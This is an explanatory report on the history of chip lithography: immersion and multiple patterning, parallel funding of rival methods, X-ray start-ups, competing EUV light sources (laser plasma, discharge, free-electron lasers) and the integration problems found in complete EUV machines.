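EUV LLC had aimed to have a machine ready for chip factories in 2004, but the first products with EUV-made chips appeared in 2019. In 2005 a conference speaker predicted, "No one will ever print a wafer for profit with EUV." Chips kept improving anyway because the industry found another way to print smaller features, which was not among the five options at Colorado Springs.

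The method was immersion, which puts a layer of water between lens and wafer, as in ASML's best DUV machines. Light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres in air has a wavelength of about 134 nanometres in water, as *Optical lithography with and without NGL for single-digit nanometer nodes* (2015) notes. This is shorter than the 157 nanometres the industry was struggling to use. In the Rayleigh formula, the water raises the numerical aperture, which cannot exceed 1 in air, to 1.35.

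If k₁ is 0.28, about the lowest practical value, the formula puts the minimum for half the distance between neighbouring lines at 58 nanometres for a 193-nanometre machine working in air with an aperture of 0.93. The minimum is 47 nanometres for a 157-nanometre machine with the same aperture and 40 for a 193-nanometre immersion machine. Immersion therefore prints smaller features than 157-nanometre light does, and it needs no new laser or lens material.

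Microscopists had long put liquid between lens and specimen, and in the 1980s engineers proposed doing the same in lithography. Lin began to promote the idea strongly in 2002, and chipmakers were using it in production before the end of the decade. Engineers had to get rid of bubbles and stop the water from leaving marks on the wafer, but they could keep their existing lasers, glass masks and much of the resist chemistry. Each of the more radical methods needed a new supply chain.

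One reason for the omission is that the Colorado Springs meeting was about what would come after optical lithography. Some participants believed that 193-nanometre light could reach 100 nanometres, but improving the existing method was not one of the options the meeting compared. Engineers had also underestimated optical lithography before. Lin cites a 1975 paper that put its practical limit at about 5 micrometres. His own 1987 forecast, that 0.18 micrometres was "not impossible", seemed very aggressive at the time but also proved too pessimistic.

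Immersion alone could not reach the dimensions of the latest chips, so chipmakers began to print a single layer in several steps. They can split a dense pattern between two masks and print the second set of lines in the gaps of the first. They can also print one set of lines, coat the sides with a thin film and remove the original lines, which leaves two narrow walls for each line. According to *Optical lithography with and without NGL for single-digit nanometer nodes*, chipmakers needed such methods after the 28-nanometre generation.

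Repeated patterning made production slower and more complicated. When several masks make up one layer, engineers often have to align a new pattern to one that was itself aligned to a third. The errors add up and can double the overlay error. ASML estimates that a 7-nanometre chip takes 34 lithography steps with DUV machines and nine with EUV. Repeated patterning gave the industry more time, but its drawbacks were a strong reason for chipmakers to want EUV.

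### Whether parallel funding saved time

Work on X-ray, electron-projection, ion-projection and 157-nanometre lithography produced no machine that chipmakers used for mass production. Immersion came from improving the existing machines, and EUV arrived about 14 years later than the roadmap required. Parallel funding did not give the industry a successor by 2005.

Funding several methods at once may still have been good insurance. In 1997 there were sensible reasons to prefer each of the other methods, and EUV survived only because Intel paid for it after the government stopped. If the industry had put all its money into the leading candidates, the EUV researchers would probably have moved to other work. A later programme would have had to reassemble them or train new people after X-ray and electron projection had failed, which could have delayed EUV by several years.

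Continuing laboratory work on a method as insurance also cost much less than taking it into production, as with the rival bomb designs at Los Alamos. In 2012 Intel, Samsung and TSMC committed $6 billion to ASML, in exchange for shares, to support EUV's further development and introduction. EUV LLC's members had committed $250 million in 1997, about 4% of that amount.

The rival methods competed for the same people and suppliers. Peter Silverman, who ran Intel's development of lithography equipment, said in 2001 that there were "not enough resources in the industry to develop both technologies", meaning EUV and electron projection. He had an interest in saying so, since Intel wanted everybody else to support EUV, but resist makers had a similar problem. They needed seven to ten years to recover the cost of developing a new resist and were still paying for the 193-nanometre generation. EUV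 needed resists that could work in a very thin surface layer, while SCALPEL and X-ray needed much more sensitive ones, so a supplier that chose the wrong method could lose its whole investment.

Even so, concentrating the money might not have been enough. VerWey estimates that research programmes of this size work best with $200 million to $300 million a year for five to ten years. EUV LLC's $250 million, spread over six years, comes to about $42 million a year. With DARPA's entire lithography budget added, the total is about $113 million a year, little more than half the low end of VerWey's range. The real total was higher, because this leaves out companies' internal spending and the Japanese and European programmes. But the gap suggests that EUV was short of money as well as having to share attention with competing technologies.

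The five candidates also shared some risks. Participants at Colorado Springs worried about resist stability in all of the methods, and all but direct writing needed a new kind of mask. Suppose that each of four methods has a 25% chance of success overall, and that there is a 30% chance of a shared problem, such as unsuitable resists, that would defeat all of them. The chance that at least one succeeds is then 58%, compared with 68% if they were independent. Adding a fifth method with the same 25% chance raises the total by four percentage points if it has the same weakness, and by ten if it avoids the shared problem. Immersion came closer to avoiding it, so it was more valuable than another exotic beam would have been.

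Whether the parallel work saved time depends on what would have happened if the industry had chosen EUV alone in 1997. To judge that, we would need to know how many of the engineers working on electron or X-ray machines could have helped with EUV's light source, masks and resists, and whether more people could have solved those problems sooner. We would also need to know whether immersion would have arrived when it did. Immersion made EUV less urgent in the early 2000s, so a world without it might have had EUV sooner but worse chips in the meantime. Chip sales fell by 32% in 2001, which would have reduced research budgets in either case.

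The years after 2005 offer a rough test of whether competition between methods was the main cause of EUV's delay. Nikon had given up electron projection by then, leaving EUV as the main candidate, but EUV still took another 14 years to reach products. If competition had been the main cause, progress should have been much faster once it ended. The test is imperfect because three toolmakers were still developing separate EUV machines, and because earlier neglect may have left more work to do. The evidence is too weak to support an estimate in years, but it suggests that parallel funding kept EUV available without shortening its development much.

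### Substrate and the return of X-ray lithography

X-ray lithography returned to public attention in October 2025, when Substrate, a San Francisco start-up, announced that it had built an X-ray machine that uses a particle accelerator. Hutcheson (2025) reports in *Substrate X-Ray Lithography* that the company had raised $100 million at a valuation of $1 billion. Substrate wants to run the machines in its own American chip factories instead of selling them. Van Gerven (2025) reports in *US startup Substrate raises $100M to take on ASML and TSMC* that it aims to cut the cost of an advanced wafer from an estimated $100,000 to under $10,000 by the end of the decade.

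A method that failed in the 1990s might work now, partly because scientists kept improving X-ray optics and compact X-ray sources for microscopes and other instruments after chipmakers had lost interest. Chipmakers also have more to gain, since the alternative is now an EUV machine that can cost $400 million rather than a cheap DUV machine. *How to Kill 2 Monopolies with 1 Tool* (Patel, Koch and colleagues, 2025) estimates that Substrate's machine would cost roughly a tenth as much as an EUV machine.

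Patel and colleagues checked each of the company's technical claims. Its published images show lines 12 nanometres wide with 24-nanometre spaces, so the pattern repeats every 36 nanometres. The most advanced chips will need patterns that repeat every 20 to 22 nanometres, although the machine may be able to print finer patterns than these images show. The 13-nanometre gaps between the ends of lines and the contact holes 30 nanometres apart are more impressive, and comparable with what the best EUV machines can print.

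Substrate's other claims are weaker or harder to check. It reports an overlay error of 1.6 nanometres or less, while ASML's latest EUV machines achieve about 0.9 even when different machines print the layers. It also says line widths vary by only 0.25 nanometres across a wafer, which is less than standard instruments can usually measure. The company has said its wafers will cost half as much as existing ones, but Patel and colleagues calculated a saving of 25% for a slightly older type of chip, using the most favourable assumptions. Their firm has worked with Substrate since 2022, but they say the analysts who assessed the technology had no access to confidential information.

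Substrate has disclosed almost nothing about how the machine works, so outsiders cannot tell how it deals with the mask problems that IBM and NTT could not overcome. X-rays may also damage transistors beneath the layer being printed. Reuters could not verify the company's claims, and experts told the Wall Street Journal that it had yet to show the same accuracy over large areas at high speed, according to excerpts on the technology site Slashdot. A report by Fox Chapel Research likened the venture to a fraud, according to Tom's Hardware's *Substrate's claims about revolutionary ASML-beating chipmaking technology scrutinized*. The images provide evidence that Substrate can print very small features, but little evidence about whether it can do so cheaply.

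In the spring of 2026, 3DTested's *Norwegian start up raises 40 million for helium atom beam lithography* (2026) described Substrate as still building its light source. Sacra's *Substrate*, an investor profile, lists no funding after the October 2025 round and says the company reached its billion-dollar valuation before earning any revenue. In August, Li's *Inversion Semiconductor targets ASML with particle-accelerator X-ray lithography* (2026) reported that another San Francisco start-up, Inversion Semiconductor, also wants to print with X-rays. Inversion has raised $500,000 from investors and shares a $750,000 government award with Lawrence Berkeley. The company admits that a test machine is years away, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *造芯片快15倍！美国初创公司要用X射线挑战ASML* (2026).

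xLight, a third American company, is developing only an accelerator-based light source, which it hopes to connect to existing EUV machines. It was seeking $350 million in June 2026, as reported by Dina (2026), in *xLight EUV bet*. This is a less ambitious branch, because ASML has already developed the rest of the machine.

Substrate hopes to have customers' finished chip designs ready for manufacture as early as 2028. Patel and colleagues think volume production could follow by the end of the decade in the best case, a schedule they call "ludicrous speed" by the industry's standards. The national laboratories announced their complete EUV prototype in 2000, and chips made with EUV reached customers 19 years later. Substrate can buy much of its other equipment and learn from the mistakes made in developing EUV, but it would have to make similar progress in about a quarter of the time.

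## Two rival light sources for EUV lithography

Companies that chose EUV still needed a way to produce the light. Lamps and ordinary lasers don't emit at 13.5 nanometres. Researchers had made early EUV images with storage rings, but these were far too large and expensive to include in every lithography machine. Developers turned to plasma, a gas so hot that its atoms have lost some of their electrons, and tried heating it in two ways. In a laser-produced plasma (LPP) source, a laser strikes a small target. In a discharge-produced plasma (DPP) source, a strong electric current passes through a gas or vapour.

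Rival companies developed both kinds of source in parallel for the same subsystem from the late 1990s until about 2013. The most important measure was power at intermediate focus, the usable EUV light, in watts, that the source delivers to the rest of the machine.

### Light from tin droplets

Fomenkov, Brandt and colleagues, in *Light sources for high-volume manufacturing EUV lithography*, describe the LPP source that ASML was using in 2017. It works in four steps:

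1. A generator squirts out a jet of molten tin, which breaks into tiny drops. About 100 of these merge into each finished droplet, 20 to 30 micrometres across, and 50,000 finished droplets a second fly through a vacuum chamber.
2. A weak laser pulse, called the pre-pulse, spreads the droplet into a wider and thinner target.
3. A much stronger pulse from a carbon dioxide laser turns the tin into plasma, which emits EUV light in all directions.
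4. A large curved mirror, the collector, reflects the light to the intermediate focus, a small opening into the rest of the machine.

The pre-pulse is necessary because the droplet is smaller than the laser beam. *Advances in EUV light sources* (Farrar, La Fontaine and colleagues, 2012) gives the width of the focused beam as about 100 micrometres. A 30-micrometre droplet covers only about 9% of the beam's area, so most of the energy would miss it. The pre-pulse also makes the tin less dense by spreading it out, which lets more of it absorb the laser light and emit EUV.

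Little of the laser's energy reaches the wafer. About 5% of it becomes EUV light of the right wavelength, so a 20-kilowatt laser produces about 1,000 watts. The collector catches about 40% of this light and reflects roughly half of what it catches, which leaves 200 watts. Gas in the chamber absorbs some of that, so delivering 200 watts takes a laser of more than 20 kilowatts. Ten more mirrors between the source and the wafer then pass on about 2% of the light.

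### Light from an electric discharge

*Laser-produced plasma versus laser-assisted discharge plasma* (Schriever, Semprez and colleagues, 2012) explains that a discharge source uses a pulse of high-voltage current to heat the material between two electrodes to nearly 200,000°C. This is simpler than hitting a flying droplet with a huge laser, and it uses less electricity.

The design's weakness is that the electrodes sit right next to the plasma, so they overheat and wear away, and the worn-off material can land on the mirrors. Cymer, an American company that made lasers for DUV machines, worked on discharge sources for years and learned to remove more than 20 kilowatts of heat from the electrodes. Its engineers wrote in Semiconductor Digest's *High-volume manufacturing requirements drive EUV source development* (2005) that this was close to the limit of known materials and cooling methods,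 and still too little for a production source. In an LPP source, by contrast, the plasma is some distance from the nearest part.

Laser-assisted discharge plasma (LDP) reduces electrode wear. Its electrodes are two rotating discs that dip into baths of liquid tin and carry a thin film up to the gap between them. A small laser evaporates a little tin from one disc, and a bank of capacitors then discharges through the vapour. The discharge wears away liquid tin, which the next turn of the disc replaces. The discs still have to carry away the heat, and they block some of the light.

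### Xenon, tin and damaged mirrors

Developers of both sources at first preferred xenon, a gas that does not stick to mirrors. But xenon plasma shines most strongly at about 11 nanometres, so little of its light is usable. In the tests that Farrar and colleagues report, xenon turned at most 1% of the laser's energy into useful light, while tin reached 5% with a carbon dioxide laser. To emit 1,000 watts of useful light, a source would therefore need at least 100 kilowatts of laser power with xenon but only 20 with tin. In 2002 the main developers of discharge sources announced that they would try tin as well.

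Tin is more efficient but much dirtier. It settles on the collector mirror, where it absorbs EUV light, and it can seep into the mirror's coating. Fast ions from the plasma also knock material off the mirror's surface. According to Semiconductor Digest, an unprotected collector would last only a few million pulses, or several minutes of production.

LPP developers protected the collector mirror by filling the chamber with low-pressure hydrogen. The hydrogen slows the ions and reacts with tin on the mirror to form stannane, a gas that pumps remove. Some stannane breaks up before it leaves and puts tin back on the mirror. More hydrogen gives better protection but absorbs more EUV light, and Fomenkov and colleagues give 20% to 30% as the largest loss designers usually accept.

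The collectors improved gradually. In early 2011, one lost 10% of its reflectivity after 2 billion pulses, equivalent to 11 hours of continuous firing at 50,000 pulses a second. A year later, a collector with a new coating showed no loss after 28 billion pulses (six and a half days), and by 2017 collectors had lasted more than 100 billion (23 days). The industry's original target for the most important parts of the source was 30,000 hours, or about three and a half years.

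### Why the published watts are hard to compare

Companies often announced impressive figures that were a poor guide to how many wafers a source could print, partly because a source emits much more light than a collector can gather. In November 2004, the German company XTREME Technologies reported that its tin discharge source emitted 400 watts, but estimated that only 50 watts could reach the rest of the machine (*EUV Source Power Reported Up*, 2004).

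Another reason is that many sources could run at high power only in short bursts. By 2012 Cymer had reached 160 watts in a test source that fired about 3% of the time, for an average of about 5 watts. Cymer's best average power was 50 watts, and the sources in customers' factories delivered 20 watts.

Those 20 watts were also steadier than the 50. A chipmaker needs the same amount of light on every part of the wafer, to within about half a percent. The pulses vary in strength, so the source holds some of its power in reserve to make up for weak ones. In ASML's first production-style machines, this reserve took up nearly 45% of the power. By 2013 it was down to about 30% in Cymer's development sources.

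### How the contest went

XTREME worked on both kinds of source in the early 2000s and then concentrated on discharge. Philips also chose discharge, while the Japanese company Gigaphoton chose laser plasma. In late 2004 discharge was ahead. XTREME and Philips each estimated that they could deliver about 50 of the 115 watts the industry thought it needed. The chair of the workshop where they presented these results called them a breakthrough that would let the industry turn to other problems.

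At the same meeting, Cymer said it was switching from discharge to laser plasma. Its engineers expected the requirement to rise well beyond 115 watts, because the power chipmakers wanted from DUV lasers had risen sixfold after those lasers entered production. If that happened, a discharge source that could reach 115 watts only with great effort could not be improved enough to meet the new requirement.

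These are some of the results that the companies announced over the next nine years:

| Date | Source | Reported usable power (watts) | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2004 | XTREME, discharge | 50 | Estimate |
| November 2004 | Philips, discharge | 50 | Estimate |
| May 2007 | Cymer, laser plasma | 25 | Bursts |
| 2010 | Gigaphoton, laser plasma | 104 | Short bursts |
| 2010 | XTREME, discharge | 34 | Continuous |
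| 2011 | Cymer, laser plasma | 10 | Sustained, in customers' machines |
| January 2013 | ASML and Cymer, laser plasma | 40 | Stable |
| February 2013 | Gigaphoton, laser plasma | 10 | Average (20 at peak) |

Gigaphoton's two results show how misleading a burst measurement can be. *Gigaphoton hits 20W with EUV source* (2013) reports that the company was supposed to deliver a 50-watt source to ASML in 2012.

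ASML used both technologies. Its two research machines of 2006, the Alpha Demo Tools, had tin discharge sources. Six NXE:3100 machines followed from 2010. Most had Cymer's laser source, but one, at the Belgian research centre imec, had a discharge source from XTREME, which by then belonged to the Japanese lighting company Ushio. ASML planned to let buyers of the next model, the NXE:3300, choose either type of source. In 2010 an ASML vice president told IEEE Spectrum that the company expected XTREME to catch up.

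XTREME's president argued that laser plasma used about ten times as much electricity for the same light, and that a trap kept the discharge source's mirrors cleaner. But the discharge source never matched laser plasma's light output. ASML bought Cymer in 2013, and the NXE:3300 and its successors all use laser plasma. Ushio later found a market for its discharge source in mask inspection, which needs much less light.

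### A target that kept rising

The rise in the required power was decisive. The industry had asked for only a few watts in 1996, and by 2000 it wanted about 50, partly because designers had added mirrors to the machine. After that, the main cause was resist. Resist makers measure sensitivity in millijoules of light per square centimetre (mJ/cm²), and a higher number means that the resist needs more light:

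| Date | Power required (watts) | Resist (mJ/cm²) |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 115 | 5 |
| 2007 | 180 | 10 |
| 2012 | 250 | 15 |

All three figures are for about 100 wafers an hour. The early target assumed that chemists would develop a very sensitive resist, but such a resist receives so little light that chance differences in the number of photons make the edges of the lines rough. Because no suitable resist existed, the source had to provide more light.

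Each increase in the power target made discharge sources look worse. In Laser Focus World's *Laser-produced plasma presents most viable route to EUV lithography* (2007), a Cymer director wrote that discharge sources had reached 10 watts and might reach 30 to 50. This estimate came from a competitor and was far below what XTREME and Philips had reported in 2004. But even 50 watts, which would have met the target in 2000, was only a fifth of the target in 2012.

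A sponsor who had kept only the leading branch in 2004 would therefore have kept the wrong one. Nelson's rule of testing several designs and then developing the best assumes that the team knows how the finished product will be judged. When a requirement is likely to rise, it makes sense to keep the branch with more room to improve, even if it is behind.

### Why two branches did not remove the delay

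Both branches needed tin to make their light sources efficient enough, so they shared many of the same problems. Each had to keep tin off its mirrors, make an expensive collector last, and increase power without worsening the damage.

A shared problem can reduce the time that a second branch saves. Suppose that each source takes either five or nine years to reach full power, with equal probability, and the faster one is chosen. One branch takes seven years on average and two take six, so the second branch saves a year. Now suppose that protecting the collector takes eight years whichever source is chosen, and that engineers work on it at the same time. One branch now takes 8.5 years on average and two take 8.25, so the second branch saves only three months.

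Choosing a winner still left years of work. Cymer's first LPP design, in 2004, used lithium droplets and an ultraviolet laser, and the company expected 7 kilowatts of laser power to produce more than 100 watts of EUV light. By 2007 it had switched to tin and a carbon dioxide laser, and forecast 100 watts by the end of that year. In 2011 its source reached 10 watts in customers' machines, with about 8 kilowatts of laser power. It passed 100 watts only after mid-2014, at least six and a half years later than forecast.

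The improvements came in a sequence that Fomenkov and colleagues describe in detail:

| Date | Main change | Share of laser energy turned into EUV | Sustained power (watts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | First design, in which the droplet itself triggers the laser | 0.8% | 10 |
| 2011–2012 | A separate small laser times and shapes each pulse | 1% | 30 |
| 2013 | Pre-pulse | 2.5% | 50 |
| From 2014 | Fourth amplifier, and mirrors instead of lenses to focus the beam | – | 40, later 100 |
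| 2015–2016 | Stronger starting pulse and amplifiers | More than 5% | 210 |

In the first design, the droplet completed the laser's optical path, so the timing was automatic but engineers could not control the shape of the pulse. A separate laser later let them control the shape and time a pre-pulse. Higher power then overheated the focusing lenses, so engineers replaced them with mirrors. Some of these steps depended on earlier ones, so a second team starting in 2004 could not simply have begun with the last.

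Cymer did speed up this work by dividing it. In 2012, it used four complete sources in its own factory to work on power, lifetime and reliability at the same time, while others ran at chipmakers. It also tested the stronger starting laser on an old set of amplifiers before the new ones were ready. The company could use the findings from all four sources because they were not competing designs.

ASML reached 250 watts in 2018, enough for 125 wafers an hour, according to ASML's *Our business strategy*. That was 14 years after Cymer picked the winning technology.

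### What the rivalry may have contributed

The discharge source still had some value, even though it lost to the laser source. ASML could put discharge sources in its research machines of 2006, so its engineers and customers could begin work on complete EUV machines about four years before the first NXE:3100 arrived. At that stage, getting a weak source early can be more useful than waiting for a strong one. This head start is probably the best argument that developing both sources saved time, although a weak laser source might have served the same purpose if ASML had asked for one.

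Competition also let ASML put pressure on its suppliers. As long as the NXE:3300 could take either source, Cymer risked losing the business to XTREME or Gigaphoton. Nobody can say how much faster Cymer worked as a result, but it missed its forecasts the whole time it had serious rivals.

Ideas may have spread between the companies too. Gigaphoton lists among its innovations the use of separate lasers for the pre-pulse and the main pulse, and Cymer later reached 50 watts with a pre-pulse. But physicists had used pre-pulses long before, so Cymer may not have learned the method from Gigaphoton. The discharge companies had also worked with tin while Cymer was still trying lithium, which suggests that Cymer could have saved some time by following them sooner.

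### From 250 watts to 1,000

ASML kept increasing the power after 2018. It had a 500-watt prototype by 2022, and its latest production machines use sources of about 600 watts and print 220 wafers an hour, according to TechSpot. In April 2025, it first demonstrated 1,000 watts. CGTN's *ASML unveils EUV light source advance that could yield 50% more chips* (2026) quotes Michael Purvis, ASML's lead source technologist, as saying that the system meets the same requirements as a source at a customer's site. This distinguishes it from the brief bursts of the early contest.

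The largest gain came from raising the number of droplets from 60,000 a second to 100,000. This was difficult because each explosion disturbs the next droplet. In Cymer's 2012 tests, the source's efficiency stayed the same up to about 60,000 droplets a second but was much lower at 80,000. Droplets that travel faster are farther apart, but the generator needs higher gas pressure to drive them. The new source also shapes each droplet with two weak pulses instead of one before the main pulse, so its lasers fire 300,000 times a second.

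ASML plans to offer 1,000 watts in production machines by 2030 and expects them to print about 330 wafers an hour. Power would rise by 67% but output by only 50%, because stronger light shortens the exposure but not the time the machine spends moving between exposures. Purvis sees "a reasonably clear path toward 1,500 watts" and no fundamental obstacle to 2,000. *ASML hits 1,000 W in EUV source proof of concept* (Van Gerven, 2026) reports a projection that output will eventually reach 400 to 500 wafers an hour.

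The planned five years between the demonstration and the product are a useful measure of how long it takes to make a working source reliable, even for a company with thousands of EUV specialists and no serious competitor.

### Free-electron lasers

A free-electron laser makes EUV light without tin. A particle accelerator brings electrons close to the speed of light and sends them between rows of magnets with alternating poles, which make them swerve from side to side and emit light. The light pushes the electrons into tight groups that radiate in step and produce an intense beam. With no droplets to spoil the collector, a free-electron laser avoids the main problem that the two plasma sources shared.

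Physicists suggested using a free-electron laser as the light source soon after Intel and its partners founded EUV LLC. Around 2013, when the plasma sources were late, ASML, the chipmaker GlobalFoundries and several laboratories studied the idea seriously. Hosler (2024), in *Brighter, Sustainable Light Sources for Moore’s Law*, explains why the industry thought it too risky. A free-electron laser is so large and expensive that it has to serve many lithography machines at once, and if it stops, they all stop. Chipmakers also like to develop a process on the same equipment they will use in production, and to add machines one at a time.

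Hosler, who favours the technology, estimates that a large factory for advanced chips earns up to $3 million an hour. The proposed remedy for downtime is to build two accelerators in separate vaults. If each were down 5% of the time and their failures were independent, both would be down at once for about 22 hours a year, which could cost the factory up to $66 million. A fault in a shared power supply could stop both and make the loss much higher.

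xLight, founded in 2021, is now building such a laser. The US government signed a final award of $150 million for it on 2 June 2026, as announced in NIST's *Department of Commerce Announces Finalization of CHIPS Incentives with xLight* (2026). The money supports the construction and demonstration of a prototype at the Albany research complex in New York State. State-funded teams in China are also working on new EUV sources, in Harbin, Shanghai and at Tsinghua University in Beijing.

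xLight wants to place its lasers outside the chip factory, where each could supply up to 16 lithography machines, according to Converge Digest's *xLight Lands $150M CHIPS Award for EUV Laser* (2026). In xLight's *Building the world’s most powerful lasers*, the company claims that its source will use a tenth of the power and water and that laser plasma "is nearing its physical limits". ASML's 1,000-watt result makes the second claim doubtful. xLight will have to compete with the plasma sources of 2030, just as the discharge companies had to meet a target that rose while they worked.

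The company aims to connect the prototype to an ASML machine and print wafers by 2028. To be convincing, the prototype must deliver high power at 13.5 nanometres for weeks at a time, as steadily as a plasma source, without damaging the machine's mirrors. A test with one machine cannot show that the laser can supply 16 machines at once, or keep them all running while technicians repair part of the accelerator.

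xLight also says that its laser could reach wavelengths as short as 2 nanometres, as Dina reports. Today's EUV mirrors reflect only a narrow band around 13.5 nanometres, so a much shorter wavelength would need new mirrors and probably new resists, and thus a new machine.

xLight needs a machine from ASML even for its first test, and ASML is committed to the rival source. Shilov (2026) reports in *ASML snubs Elon Musk-backed particle accelerator chipmaking tech* that ASML turned down accelerator-based light in September 2026 and reaffirmed its plan for a 1,000-watt plasma source. If xLight's prototype works, chipmakers could press ASML to support it, as ASML once used XTREME and Gigaphoton to press Cymer.

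## What could be learned only from complete EUV machines

A light source can reach its power target on a test stand and still perform badly in a lithography machine, because the mirrors, the vacuum, the stages and the resist all affect how much of the light is useful. Engineers find this out during integration, when they join separately developed subsystems into a complete machine. Between 2001 and 2019, EUV developers went through integration at least five times, once at the American national laboratories and then at ASML:

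| Machine | Year | What was new | Target (wafers an hour) | Early result (wafers an hour) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering test stand | 2001 | First complete EUV machine to scan a full-size field | 10 | About 0.5 (estimate) |
| Alpha demo tools | 2006 | Numerical aperture raised from 0.1 to 0.25 | 5 | 0.05 |
| NXE:3100 | 2010 | Two wafer stages, and a laser-plasma source in most machines | 60 | About 7 (estimate) |
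| NXE:3300B | 2013 | Aperture of 0.33 | 125 | 9 |
| NXE:3400B | 2017 | Better illumination and a 250-watt source | 125 | 125 to 140 |

*LPP Source Development and Operation in the Engineering Test Stand* (Goldsmith, Kubiak and Ballard, 2010) gives the test stand's target, and *EUVL into production* (Stoeldraijer, Ockwell and Wagner, 2009) gives ASML's targets for the next three machines. *Extreme UV Keeps Pace with Moore's Law* (Fomenkov, Hsu and van Es) reports that the first alpha machine took more than 21 hours to expose one wafer. That was about a hundred times longer than planned. *Productivity gains*, a chart of ASML's data, shows the NXE:3300B at 9 wafers an hour in early 2014 and the NXE:3400B at 140 in 2018. Phones containing chips made with EUV went on sale in 2019.

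### Parallel work on the test stand

The three national laboratories built the engineering test stand with EUV LLC's money. *System integration and performance of the EUV engineering test stand* (Tichenor, Ray-Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2001) describes how the laboratories divided the work. Separate teams developed the illuminator, the projection optics and the stages at the same time. The illuminator team began with a 40-watt laser while others prepared one of about 1,700 watts. The optics team supplied a trial set of mirrors so that assembly could start before the final set was ready. Engineers tested the vibration isolation using dummy weights in place of the optics and the stages' measuring equipment. The laboratories hoped to have the machine running six months earlier than first planned.

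Final assembly was much harder to divide between crews, because a second crew would have had nothing to align until the first had finished installing. The engineers installed the optics and the stages in the main chamber, aligned them and tested the stages. Then they took the parts out again, moved the chamber next to the light source, lined up the two chambers and ran more tests. They added the robot that loads wafers only after those tests.

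By 2002 the stages were steadier than the design required. It allowed 7 nanometres of jitter while the wafer moved at 10 millimetres a second, and Tichenor, Replogle and colleagues (2002), in *Performance upgrades in the EUV Engineering Test Stand*, measured between 2 and 4 nanometres over most of the stage's travel. But the steadier stages did not make the machine faster. The engineers were running the source at a third of its laser power to protect the mirrors, and they printed at 0.14 millimetres a second. At that speed, a field 32.5 millimetres long takes almost four minutes, compared with about three seconds at 10 millimetres a second, and a wafer with 30 fields takes about two hours.

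In 2003, engineers from the test stand's sponsors reported in *Engineering Tests Stand (ETS) Updates* (Lee, Chandhok and colleagues, 2003) that two years of operation had shown that EUV "has no surprises". EUV chips took another 16 years to reach products. The engineers had good reason to be pleased, since every part of the method had worked in one machine. But they had tested it under easy conditions, with a weak source that couldn't reveal the faults a strong one causes. One of their resists needed only 2.4 millijoules per square centimetre, far less than the resists that chipmakers later used. The mirrors removed for inspection had been through about 50 million pulses, which ASML's 2017 source would fire in 17 minutes.

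### Mirrors, water, tin and hydrogen

Mirror contamination is one fault that depends on several subsystems at once. The laboratories had tested materials and baked cables to keep oily vapours out of the test stand, and most of the gas that remained was water vapour. Sample plates showed that this gas did not threaten the mirrors in the dark, but under EUV light the water could oxidise their silicon surface. Adding ethanol prevented the oxidation, but the light also broke up traces of hydrocarbons, which left carbon on the mirrors.

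After 20 months at low power, the reflectivity of one set of mirrors had fallen from 66% to between 48% and 56%, according to Tichenor and colleagues' 2002 paper. A layer of carbon 20 to 30 nanometres thick caused most of the loss. A mirror at 52% reflects about a fifth less light than it did when new. The engineers could clean the carbon off, but they would not have found it by testing the vacuum without light or the mirrors in perfectly clean conditions.

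ASML's machines have a harder version of this problem because their source contains tin. Hydrogen protects the collector mirror by slowing the fast tin ions and carrying tin away. Fomenkov and colleagues explain that the plasma heats the hydrogen and thins it, so the protection weakens as the power increases. Engineers therefore have to pump fresh gas through the chamber at a high rate. Tin also builds up on the chamber walls, where it can block the exhaust, alter the flow of gas, and drip onto the collector, which faces upwards.

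If one team tested the mirror coating in clean hydrogen and another tested the droplet generator without firing the laser, both parts could pass. Neither team would have seen the hot gas or the tin on the walls, which appear only when the laser, droplets, gas and mirror are all working together.

Hydrogen also caused trouble farther along the beam. ASML keeps a little of it around the other mirrors, at about one twenty-thousandth of atmospheric pressure, to prevent oxidation and remove carbon. In van de Kerkhof, Cloin and colleagues (2019), *Defectivity Improvements Enabling HVM for EUV Scanners*, ASML engineers list two drawbacks: the gas carries particles around the machine, and the EUV light creates a chemically active plasma in it. A particle that lands on the patterned side of the mask can print the same defect in every field on the wafer. Engineers found that particles reached the mask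 faster when the source was more powerful, so improving the source made the mask harder to keep clean.

### Heat, vibration and alignment

A machine can also lose accuracy because one subsystem disturbs another. The test stand measured the position of its wafer stage by reflecting laser beams off mirrors on the platform that held the wafer. Uneven heating of the motor's magnets could bend those mirrors, and the control system, relying on them, would then move the wafer to the wrong place. The engineers replaced the platform with one made of Zerodur, a glass-ceramic that hardly expands when heated, and redesigned the magnet mounts.

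Moving cables occasionally pushed the stages off position, and these errors were difficult to correct in software because they did not repeat. Other errors came from interactions between the control method and the measuring system, and Tichenor and colleagues describe such errors as often the hardest to identify. The plasma's pulses also caused electrical interference, so engineers put the sensors' electronics in shielded boxes on the stages and delayed sending the data until the interference had died away.

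These faults affected positioning, which is one part of overlay. A simple calculation shows how they can make a machine miss its overlay target even if every subsystem has met its own. The target for the NXE:3100 was 4.5 nanometres. Suppose the designers allow the optics, the wafer stage and the mask stage an error of 2.5 nanometres each. If the errors are independent, they combine as the square root of the sum of their squares:

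√(2.5² + 2.5² + 2.5²) = 4.3 nanometres

The machine passes. But if one heat source causes all three errors in the same direction, they add up to 7.5 nanometres, and the machine fails even though each team can show that its part is within specification.

The laser also has to line up with the tin droplets. In ASML's machines the laser usually stands on the floor below, and mirrors direct its beam up to the droplets. EE Journal (2014) reports that some kind of laser misalignment shut down TSMC's machine during early testing of a 30-watt source. Cymer could test a laser in its own factory, but it could test the alignment in TSMC's building only after installing the machine there.

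When the parts of a machine are put together, engineers can sometimes correct a problem in one part by changing another. The test stand's optics scattered some light, known as flare, which made the width of printed lines vary by up to 13 nanometres from place to place. Lee and colleagues report that Intel's engineers reduced this variation to 1.3 nanometres by adjusting the pattern on the mask. The engineers needed prints from the complete machine to check their model of the flare.

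### How the resist changed the source's job

The source's power target depended on the resist, which was not part of the machine. Fomenkov and colleagues estimate that machines of about 2017 needed roughly 10 watts of source power for each millijoule per square centimetre the resist required, to print 100 wafers an hour. By that rule, the 2.4-millijoule resist from the test stand would need 24 watts. The tests of the NXE:3300B reported in *EUV lithography* (2014) used about 16 millijoules, which would require 160 watts.

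The machine can therefore be too slow even if the source meets its original target. At 100 wafers an hour, each wafer takes 36 seconds. Fomenkov and colleagues assume that the machine spends about 60% of that time, or 21.6 seconds, on exposure and the rest on movement and other tasks. If the resist needs twice as much light, exposure takes 43.2 seconds and the total time per wafer rises to 57.6 seconds. Throughput falls to about 62 wafers an hour at the same source power.

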